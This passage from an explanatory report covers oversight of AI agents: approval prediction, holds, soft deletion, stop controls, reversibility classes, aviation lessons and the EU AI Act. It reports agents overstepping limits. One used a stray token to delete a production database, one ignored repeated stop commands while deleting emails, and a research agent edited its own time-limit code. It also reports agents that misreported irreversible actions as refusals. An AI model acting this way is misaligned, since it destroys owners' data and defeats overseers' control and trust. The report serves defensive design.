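When the predictor handled only the 25.9% of requests on which it was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the user would still have to answer the other three quarters. Across all requests, the predictor wrongly granted access in 15.2% of the cases where the user would have refused.

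Accuracy depended heavily on past answers. With none, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time. Always answering yes would have been slightly better, at 69.3%, because people agreed to 5,244 of the 7,563 requests. With one to four past answers, accuracy rose to 77.7%. Accuracy also varied by user, averaging 97.6% for the most predictable fifth and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Wu and colleagues tested it only on answers that people had marked as "always" or "never". That leaves out the cases where people wanted to decide again next time, which are likely to be the hardest to predict and the ones where a wrong guess would annoy the user most.

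A deeper problem is that the user's answer may be wrong. Participants agreed to share data 78.2% of the time when they mistakenly believed the agent needed it. A predictor trained on such answers learns to make the same mistake. One that perfectly predicted the answers of Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have approved 910 of the dangerous commands.

Predicting the user's answer makes more sense for matters of taste, where that answer is right by definition. The owner may be willing to give a courier the shop's address but not a personal phone number, and a program could learn this from a few examples. Prediction is less suited to deciding whether to delete 10,000 order records, because the owner could say yes and later regret it.

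## Delaying, stopping and undoing actions

A rule, a person or an automated reviewer will eventually let a wrong action through. Suppose the lamp shop's agent picks the wrong cut-off date and the owner approves the deletion of 10,000 order records. How much the shop loses then depends on how fast the deletion runs, how soon somebody can stop it and whether the shop can recover the records.

### Dry runs and staged changes

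A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it. For the deletion, it could return the number of matching records, their oldest and newest dates, and how many have an open claim. A dry run can't reverse anything, so it protects the shop only if somebody reads the report before the real run.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform's `plan` command lists the changes it would make, and `apply` makes them. *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, a post by dsr12 (2026) on a programmers' forum, quotes Grigorev as saying that he let the agent run both without reviewing the plan himself. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on Grigorev's blog, alexeyondata, explains that a Terraform command run by the agent wiped the live system behind his course platform, though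 he later restored the database. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Someone reading a list of planned deletions might well have noticed the difference.

Staging keeps proposed changes in a batch until somebody releases them. Railway, a company that hosts websites and databases, shows customers how the proposed setup differs from the current one and lets them discard individual changes before applying the rest. The shop's agent could mark the 10,000 records for deletion and let the owner take the ones with open claims out of the batch. Staging can't undo the deletions once the owner releases the batch. A batch can also become outdated if it waits too long, since a customer may open a claim on a marked record the next day.

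### Holds and soft deletion

A hold delays an approved action so that somebody can still cancel it. The shop's mailing tool could keep a newsletter in the outbox for ten minutes, and its refund tool could keep a large refund until the evening. A hold gives no protection after it ends, and the owner can't take back an address that an email has disclosed to 2,000 customers. A hold on email also doesn't help if the agent discloses the same address through a web form that has no hold.

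Soft deletion puts a hold on erasing data: the software hides the records at once but erases them only after a set period. That period has to be longer than the owner's likely absence. With a 48-hour limit, records deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday would be erased at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone opened the shop's accounts on Monday. The agent must not be able to erase the hidden records early or shorten the period. Even if the owner restores every record, the shop will have had to work without them in the meantime.

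### How many records the shop loses

The loss from the mistaken deletion depends on three numbers: the rate of deletion in records per second, the reaction time and the length of any hold, both in seconds. If somebody stops the deletion before it finishes:

records lost = rate × (reaction time − hold)

The result can't fall below zero or exceed 10,000. The reaction time runs from the owner's approval until the stop takes effect.

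| Rate and hold | Stopped after 90 seconds | After 5 minutes | After 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 records a second, no hold | 4,500 lost | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 record a second, no hold | 90 | 300 | 720 |
| 50 a second, ten-minute hold | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 a second, ten-minute hold | 0 | 0 | 120 |

At 50 records a second, deleting all 10,000 takes 200 seconds, so an owner who steps away for a few minutes may lose everything. At one a second, it takes about two and three quarter hours. The shop doesn't need the old records deleted quickly, so the delay does almost no harm in this case. The deletion tool has to enforce the limit itself, because a single database statement could otherwise remove all the records almost at once.

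Rate and spending caps limit a loss but don't reverse it, so the 90 records are still gone. Caps also depend on somebody noticing the mistakes. If nobody checks the refunds for a week, a daily limit of $1,000 allows $7,000 in mistakes. Many people do check late. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of respondents said they check an agent's work once it has finished.

### Snapshots and compensating actions

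A snapshot is a copy of a system at one moment. If the shop copies its database every night at 2 a.m., it can recover the deleted orders from the copy. It has to restore only the missing rows, because restoring the whole database would overwrite the day's new orders. A snapshot covers only the system it came from, so it can't reverse a payment or unsend an email. It must also be stored where the deletion can't affect it. Tom's Hardware reports that Grigorev's recovery snapshots disappeared along with his database.

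When an action can't be reversed exactly, the shop can take a compensating action, which offsets the first action without restoring the earlier state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces the method in databases to the Saga pattern of 1987. Each step in a long process has a compensating step, and if the process fails, software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Suppose the agent has refunded the wrong customer, marked the order as refunded and emailed the customer. The software would send a correction, remove the mark and ask for the money back. Only removing the mark restores the earlier state, because the customer has already read the first email and may refuse to return the money.

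### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match.

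The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's host. It searched for an API token, a password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete production data. One call removed the database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. When he asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, though such explanations are weak evidence of why an agent acted.

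Railway already gave customers 48 hours to change their minds after deleting a volume from its web dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on the company's blog. The agent used the API, so there was no delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour period to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too.

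A narrower token would also have prevented the loss. Crane complained that Railway didn't offer one. Abdelwahab said it did, but conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the option obvious. Both have reputations to protect, but they agree on what this token could do.

PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. The payment provider Stripe kept billing newer subscribers whose accounts were missing from the restored database, because restoring the database did not change Stripe's records. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full. The recovery could not undo the disruption to rental companies during the outage, which lasted 30 hours according to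 Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

No stop button would have helped Crane, since nobody reacts to an unexpected call within nine seconds.

### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had time to react but no working way to stop her agent. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent she controlled through a messaging app, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

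Her real inbox was much larger. Yue believes that its size triggered compaction, in which the software summarises a long conversation to fit the model's context, and that the summary dropped her instruction. She had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and wondered afterwards whether she had missed one.

In a screenshot that Willison (2026) describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to trash old messages. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and killed all the processes there. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The commands moved messages to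 the trash, which Gmail normally keeps for 30 days, so soft deletion probably left her a way to recover many of them.

Every safeguard Yue used was text for the model to interpret. An enforced "ask" rule would have prevented the deletions, and a stop control that worked from her phone would have stopped them sooner. The agent apologised afterwards and saved another text rule, this one to get explicit approval in future.

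Three more minutes of this would be disastrous for the shop. At 50 records a second, the 5,500 records left after the first 90 seconds would be gone within another two minutes.

### Where a stop takes effect

A stop request sent as a chat message takes effect only when the model reads it and acts on it. Until then, the current command keeps running. The model may also respond by trying to repair what it has done, which means taking more actions after the user has asked it to stop. The user can't be sure whether the agent has finished, paused or started something else.

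Software can instead look for stop phrases and end the run without consulting the model. According to the notes for version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) expanded its list to include "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that", two of the messages Yue had sent. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Please leave the March emails alone" would presumably go to the model as ordinary text. Users therefore type both stop commands and ordinary messages into the same text box, and can't see from it which wordings will stop the run. A separate button that always stops the run would avoid this problem.

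Ending the process stops the agent from choosing further actions, but it can't recall requests the agent has already sent. If the owner kills the shop's agent after 90 seconds, 4,500 records are gone and 5,500 remain, unless the tool ran the whole deletion as a single transaction, which the database would normally cancel in full. A refund already on its way to the payment provider will go through, though the agent may not have marked the order as refunded. The nightly program will still pay any refunds the agent has added to its table. Queued work can also start the unwanted actions again, so OpenClaw's (2026) notes for an earlier version describe a session reset that aborts the active run, clears the queue and reports a failure if the run doesn't stop in time. Without that failure report, the owner may walk away while the agent is still working.

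Restarting the agent can lead it to repeat an action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the world, which software can reverse only in part. If the owner rewinds the conversation to before the refund, the agent has no record of paying it and may pay again. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites work by Li (2026) in which leading agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of cases where the outcome of the first attempt was uncertain or the request had arrived twice. Idempotency keys reduced such repeats from 28% to 4%, presumably in a separate set of runs. Each key is a unique number that lets the provider recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

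Withdrawing an agent's credentials makes the payment provider or database refuse its next request. The owner doesn't need to find the process, and any script the agent left running loses access too. But the provider may still complete requests it has already accepted, and some tokens keep working until they expire. A task with several steps can also stop partway, for example after the agent issues a refund but before it sends the email explaining it, and the agent no longer has the access it would need to clean up. Any other software that shares the token loses access as well, which is another reason to give the agent its own. An agent whose credentials fail may also look for others, as the PocketOS agent did.

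The owner could kill the process, then revoke the agent's credentials, then compare the order database with the payment provider's records to find what the agent left unfinished.

### Classifying actions by reversibility

Software can set the right delay only if it has information on which actions the shop can undo. *POLAR* sorts actions into five tiers and gives each a score from 0 to 1. A person classifies every tool and sets a weight, *w*, for their confidence in the classification. The last column of this table applies the tiers to the shop.

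| Tier | Score | Shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Another action reverses it exactly | *w* | Pausing the newsletter |
| Another action reverses it if a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Deleting records that a complete backup covers |
| Another action compensates for it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Refunding a customer |
| It uses something up for good | 0 | Spending a single-use voucher |
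| It has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing customers |

A series of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. In the main tests, *POLAR* blocked anything that scored below 0.80. If the shop set *w* at 0.95 and the loss on a refund at 0.3, the refund would score about 0.67, so the software would block it. The software would also block every email, but it would allow the deletion if the backup existed.

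That strictness may help explain the mixed results. Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms customer service, and the average score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues point out that these results measure whether agents completed their tasks, not how much harm the blocks prevented. When an action scores low, a shop would do better to trigger a hold or a prompt than to block it.

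Other schemes divide actions differently. Kovalenko and Redchych use four types: pure calculation, reading, writing that somebody can correct later, and destructive actions. They class a sent email as destructive because its recipients have read it, whereas under the Model Context Protocol's labels it would be an addition. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) has ten broad categories for actions on a phone, including whether the user can reverse an action, what the reversal causes and what happens if the action runs twice. *Revisable by Design* gives each task a reversibility ratio, which it treats as known before work begins. For the shop's deletion, the ratio would be known in advance only if the software had checked that last night's backup finished.

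### How well people and models judge reversibility

There is little direct evidence on whether people can tell which actions they will be able to undo. In Yan's experiment, one unrequested action was to permanently delete an old work timesheet. Among people who had to approve every action, 35.3% allowed it, the same share that allowed $12 of travel insurance. The word "permanently" doesn't seem to have made them more careful, although losing a timesheet that nobody needs does little harm.

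Research on models has mostly measured whether agents refrain from acting when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with tasks it should not. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

In tests by Kovalenko and Redchych, an untrained small model deleted or sent something 94 times without the required confirmation. After training, the models learned to confirm, but they tied the habit to the names of particular tools and lost much of it with new ones. Adding labels that described each tool's effect helped only a little. This is a reason to build the hold into the deletion tool, where it works whether or not the model recognises the danger.

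*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gave agents incomplete information about which record a request referred to. Agents acted more often when the user could undo the action. But in one version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the uncertainty in at most half of the runs where they acted. When the cancellation was irreversible, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other matching record in 63% of the runs where it acted, after the cancellation had gone through. An owner who doesn't know about the uncertainty has no reason to use the undo button, so the shop's software should send a notice with the record count and the deadline whenever a hold begins.

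## Aviation and technology-studies principles in open-ended tasks

Prompts, rules, reviewers and holds all divide work between the shop owner and the agent. Engineers debated how to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed, and they took their principles from aircraft, factories and undersea vehicles, where designers knew most of the task in advance. The shop's agent rarely has a task that is known so well in advance, so the owner should check what each principle assumes before relying on it.

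### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The next table lists the levels, paraphrased from the textbook chapter *Automation* by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), and matches each to an arrangement in the lamp shop.

| Level | What the computer does | In the lamp shop |
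|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The owner reads complaints and issues refunds alone |
| 2 | Offers every option | The agent lists all the ways to settle a complaint |
| 3 | Narrows the options | The agent suggests a refund or a replacement |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent recommends a $40 refund, which the owner issues by hand |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The owner answers a confirmation prompt |
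| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it in time | The newsletter waits in the outbox for ten minutes |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Small refunds go through, and the owner gets a notice |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | Small refunds appear only in a log |
| 9 | Informs the person only if it decides to | The agent chooses which refunds to mention in its evening summary |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The owner has no record and no way to stop the agent |

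The owner might put the $40 refund at level 7, because a mistake costs little, and the email to 2,000 customers at level 5. The deletion spans two levels because it needs the owner's approval beforehand (level 5) and a period afterwards when the owner can still restore the records (closest to the veto at level 6).

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied levels separately to four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The shop's three actions divide like this:

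| | Gathering | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The agent finds the complaint and the order | The agent concludes that the lamp arrived broken | The agent chooses $40 | The tool pays and notifies the owner |
| Email | The agent collects the addresses | The agent works out whose delivery is late | The owner approves the text and the list | The tool sends after a hold |
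| Deletion | The agent searches the old orders | The agent works out which ones nobody needs | The owner approves the cut-off date | The tool hides the records and erases them later |

Rating each stage separately shows a weakness that a single level of automation would hide. The owner decides whether to send the email, but relies entirely on information the agent has gathered and analysed. If the agent collected the wrong addresses, the owner may approve a well-written message to the wrong people. An approval prompt that takes the recipient list directly from the shop's own records leaves less of the earlier stages to the agent.

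Parasuraman and his colleagues would choose the level of automation for each stage mainly by its effect on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They would then consider the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. This works if the designer can list the functions to automate. Around the time of the 1978 report, an operator at MIT could program a robot arm to unscrew a nut. The arm turned the nut, pulled on it and measured the resistance. It tried again if the nut held and returned control if the nut came free. The operator had written every branch and could press a stop button at any point.

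An agent chooses many of its own steps, so nobody can assign each step a level beforehand. Even a level the owner has set for one tool can be misleading. Suppose the owner requires approval for refunds but lets the agent email one customer at a time without asking. The agent could promise a customer $400 by email, and the shop might have to honour it.

Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, objects to the assumption that more automation means less human control. A programmable thermostat, for example, automates more of a house's heating and also gives the householder more control over the temperature. He would divide control between people and software task by task, so a driver could choose the route while software did most of the parking. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to David Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may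 not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Despite these criticisms, the levels still give the owner a good list of settings for a narrow tool, such as whether it asks, waits or only reports. But the owner would learn very little from a single level for the whole agent, which might issue refunds at level 7, send emails at level 5 and draft complaints policies at level 3 within the same hour.

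### Hard and soft limits

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Airbus (2023) explains that it extended automatic protection to all the critical operational limits of its airliners through digital fly-by-wire, in which computers process a pilot's commands before the control surfaces move. Airbus largely introduced this technology on the A320 in 1988. It uses hard limits, which a pilot can't exceed while the protection is active.

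Boeing uses soft limits on its fly-by-wire aircraft, starting with the 777, according to the magazine Airways. As the aircraft approaches a limit, warnings sound and the controls become heavier, but the pilot can exceed the limit by applying enough force. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* quotes Boeing's principle that the pilot is "the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane".

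The disagreement matters most in an emergency. Engineers typically design airliners for loads of up to 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 G), with a safety factor of 1.5, so the structure should survive about 3.75 G. According to Aviation Today (1999), a pilot about to hit a mountain could pull 5 G in a Boeing. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for the US pilots' union, argued for allowing this because hitting the ground would damage the aircraft more than pulling too hard might.

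Both designs depend on engineers knowing where danger begins, on sensors that measure how close the aircraft is, and on every command passing through the computers. A refund can meet the same conditions. The owner can write down the safe region in one line:

allowed refund = amount ≤ $50, and payee = the card that paid, and the day's total ≤ $1,000

Recipients and deletions also have measurable limits. The mailing tool can reject any address outside the customer list, and the deletion tool can reject a request if there is no backup or the cut-off date is too recent.

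Nobody can write a similar line for a good answer to an angry customer. Whether the answer is fair, true and discreet depends on facts that the tool call doesn't contain. The problem grows with the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions and so can't list every possible sequence of actions and failures. Where the owner can't define the safe region, the best substitute is something like Boeing's heavier controls, such as a longer hold for an email unlike any the shop has sent before.

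Airbus and Boeing disagree about how much authority to give a trained pilot. In the shop, both the owner and the agent issue commands, and they should have different authority. Rogers's argument supports letting the owner exceed a limit, for example by refunding $60 through the payment provider's own website. It doesn't extend to the agent, which should be unable to exceed its limits because the supposed emergency may come from an attacker's email.

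A limit on an agent is hard only if the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a scientific research agent that the company Sakana AI tested in 2024. When some experiments ran past the time limit, the agent should have made them faster, but it tried to edit the code that set the limit.

### Air France 447

Hard limits also need reliable data. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) says the captain had left the cockpit, leaving two co-pilots at the controls.

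The French investigators' account, BEA's *Final Report* (2012), begins with ice crystals blocking the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. In the usual mode, the software would have prevented the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

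The investigators found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed data with the procedure for it and noticed too late that the aircraft had left its flight path. The automation gave control to two co-pilots who had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and who now had less protection than they were used to. The side-stick was a moded control, like the pedals at Munich, and its mode had just changed.

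The aircraft's software turned off some protections because it no longer had the data to apply them reliably, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air for sensor repairs. The shop can usually pause refunds, so if the refund tool can't look up an order, it shouldn't issue refunds until the lookup works again. Delaying a customer's $40 refund by a day does much less harm than letting the shop issue refunds without a limit.

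Some agents hand control back in a way that resembles the accident. When Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, a person who may not have been watching has to judge an action that the reviewer has already had trouble with. It would be safer for the agent to stop, list what it has finished and what it was trying to do, and let the person read this before any prompt appears. Few shop tasks have a four-minute deadline, so the delay would do little harm.

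### Supervising an agent that rarely fails

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. Operators have to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people can't stay attentive to a screen on which little happens for much more than half an hour, and the skills they need to take over fade without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

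The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A shop owner with a good agent is in a similar position. Suppose the owner checks 20 calls every working day and one in 1,000 is wrong. A wrong call then comes up about once every ten weeks. If a better model halves the error rate, mistakes will come up about once every 20 weeks, and the owner will get even less practice at recognising them.

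In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of supervision with 36 people and a coding agent. Each person was responsible for six short Python programs. Two were correct, two had defects that the supplied checks caught, and two had silent defects that the checks missed. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

People failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time was a better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect, averaging 10.8 minutes for the ones they fixed and 5.8 minutes for the ones they missed.

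The results also fit Bainbridge's point about skill. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So an owner who has used agents for a year may be no better at checking the shop's accounts than one who started last week, unless they also understand accounting.

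A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but one of the 11 that came after a failed check and then one correct program. The lower figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the true drop could be much smaller. Still, the shop owner may see hundreds of correct calls between mistakes.

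Better displays have helped less than designers might hope. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface for checking a web-browsing agent's answers. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve employees of a technology company used it for half of their tasks and an ordinary record of the agent's steps for the other half.

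| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was too small and uncertain to count as an improvement, and people who accepted wrong answers became more confident. The interface displayed the agent's own claims, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. In an earlier test by the same researchers, people often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's steps looked reasonable. Each test had 12 people, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

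Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice in a simulator. The shop owner could similarly handle ten complaints a month without the agent, to keep a sense of what a normal refund looks like. This remedy depends on the work repeating, so it won't prepare the owner to supervise a tax calculation the shop has never needed before.

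Limiting what reaches the supervisor may help more than adding calls for attention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### What airlines have that the shop lacks

Aviation makes supervision work with a good deal of outside support.

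| | Airline | Lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| People | Pilots train for the type of aircraft, practise failures in simulators and work in pairs | The owner learns by using the agent and usually works alone |
| Software | Regulators approve the design and significant changes to it | A provider can change the model, a tool or a default setting overnight |
| Task | The crew flies a planned route and has procedures for known failures | The agent does whatever the owner asks for |

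The checklist shows how much this support matters. In 1935, two of the best test pilots in the United States crashed the prototype Boeing 299 bomber because the crew had forgotten to release a lock on its control surfaces. *Safety behaviours* (2019), a guide from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, describes how Boeing responded with four checklists, for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing. Each Apollo 11 astronaut later spent more than 100 hours in a simulator learning to use checklists.

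A checklist works only when somebody knows the necessary steps in advance. A shop owner can't write one for "sort out the complaints", but can write one for sending a mass email, with lines for the number of recipients, the source of the list and any personal data in the text. Narrow tools let the shop use aviation procedures for the few actions that need them, while the rest of the task stays open-ended.

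The other forms of support are harder to borrow. Passi and Singh, who observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents, argue that to oversee an agent effectively, people must understand the system, see its actions, control its behaviour and be able to intervene in time. They want the companies that deploy agents to give supervisors training, time and authority. That is good advice for a hospital or a bank, but in the lamp shop the supervisor and the company are the same person, so whoever builds the agent has to take more of the responsibility.

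Most studies of agent users also involve people with better support than the shop owner has. In the 2026 study *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same technology company. Most participants had generous budgets and delegated fairly small tasks, so they could review the work afterwards and treat live monitoring as optional. A shop owner who gives an agent a week's worth of complaints may find it much harder to work this way.

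### What an approved plan covers

Social scientists have focused more on what people mean when they give a machine an instruction. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that plans are a resource for action but don't determine it. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water has to respond to the currents. The photocopier's designers had treated the user's actions as steps in a plan. The machine could detect only a few of them, such as a button press, so it often gave instructions for a situation the user wasn't in.

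Suppose a shop's agent proposes to "delete orders from before 2019 that nobody needs", and the owner clicks "approve". The agent then finds 300 old orders for lamps with a ten-year warranty. The owner's approval doesn't settle whether anybody needs those records, because the owner wasn't thinking about warranties when giving it. The agent has to decide what the plan means, but the record will show only that the owner approved the plan.

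Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw the same thing in a less serious task. They asked people to use an agent to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium whose prices varied by day. Of the three people who noticed the variation, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest, and the third only weekend prices. In other tasks, several people changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found, for example by adding dishes to a food order. In all these cases, the agent had no complete plan to follow at the start.

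Suchman's criticism applies less well to the agent's side of the exchange. The photocopier followed fixed plans, whereas a modern agent can revise its plan when it finds something unexpected. This makes the owner's approval harder to interpret, because the agent may carry out a different plan from the one the owner approved. Passi and Singh call this the goal-plan-execution gap.

Approving the plan with limits, such as a maximum number of records, would reduce the damage. But the owner can exclude orders under warranty only if they think of warranties, and the agent may not recognise that warranties matter, so the shop would still want a soft deletion.

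### Who made the decision

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, studied robots and automation in the deep sea, aviation, war and space. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he argued that full autonomy is a myth. Machines that seem to act alone carry out decisions people made earlier or elsewhere, and better automation changes who makes those decisions and when. Shneiderman gives a similar account of NASA's Mars rovers, which steer around obstacles by themselves while controllers on Earth choose destinations, deal with broken equipment and take advantage of unexpected discoveries.

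The mistaken deletion also involves several people's decisions. The agent's provider trained the model and chose the default mode, a developer decided what the prompt would show, and the owner chose the backup schedule and clicked "approve". Mindell's argument is useful here because it explains why "the agent did it" is not a full explanation.

But his examples depend on institutions that connect these people. A rover's controllers can talk to the engineers who built it, and they share an employer and a mission. The shop owner has probably never spoken to anyone who built the agent, and the provider doesn't know that the shop sells lamps with a ten-year warranty. Human decisions still shape what the agent does, but none of these people can see all of those decisions.

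This makes it easy to blame the person closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper that used Air France 447 as one of its cases. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, despite having had only limited control over it.

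A confirmation prompt can easily produce this result. It records the owner's name and the time of the click, but may not record what the prompt left out. Passi and Singh point to OpenAI's 2025 announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the company assured users that "you're always in control" because the agent asks before consequential actions and users can stop it. They reply that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

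Elish's argument is compatible with blaming owners for some approvals. An owner who approved a deletion after seeing "10,000 records, including 300 under warranty, no backup" deserves most of the blame, while one who saw only "Clean up old orders?" deserves much less. A fair investigator would ask whether an attentive person could have recognised the mistake from what was on the screen, in the time available, and whether refusing would have stopped it. The shop should therefore keep a copy of each prompt as the owner saw it, along with the owner's answer.

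### Direct manipulation or delegation

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes publicly debated whether people should delegate work to software agents. Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage everything themselves. She said an agent could learn a user's habits and interests, watch for things the user would miss, and keep working across sessions and programs.

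Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects, for example by dragging a file into a folder. He argued that it lets people explore, predict what will happen and feel in charge. With a good overview and filters, users can find what matters without an agent choosing for them. He also warned against confusing human responsibilities with those of machines, and against interfaces that present software as a person or cause users to lose their skills.

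Hornbæk and colleagues report that the two later agreed that users should be able to manipulate their agents directly. This idea developed into mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step.

The arguments for agents and for direct manipulation each relied on conditions that the shop meets only in part. The agents of the 1990s mostly sorted email or recommended music, so a wrong guess rarely did much harm. An agent that guesses which customers deserve a refund can lose money or treat people unfairly. Direct manipulation works best when the user can see and handle the objects. Dragging 10,000 order records into a bin one by one is impractical, and a filter that selects them all is already a small piece of automation.

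Shneiderman's case is strongest for the moment an action takes effect. The owner can look at a list of recipients, remove three and press a button that always sends to exactly that list. Maes's case is stronger for the work beforehand, such as reading the complaints and finding the late deliveries. But the owner still has to judge that work, and recent evidence on this is discouraging. In *Looks Fine to Me*, which Maes co-wrote, people confidently accepted an agent's defective code.

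### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law has turned some of these principles into duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

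The supervisor must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

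Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

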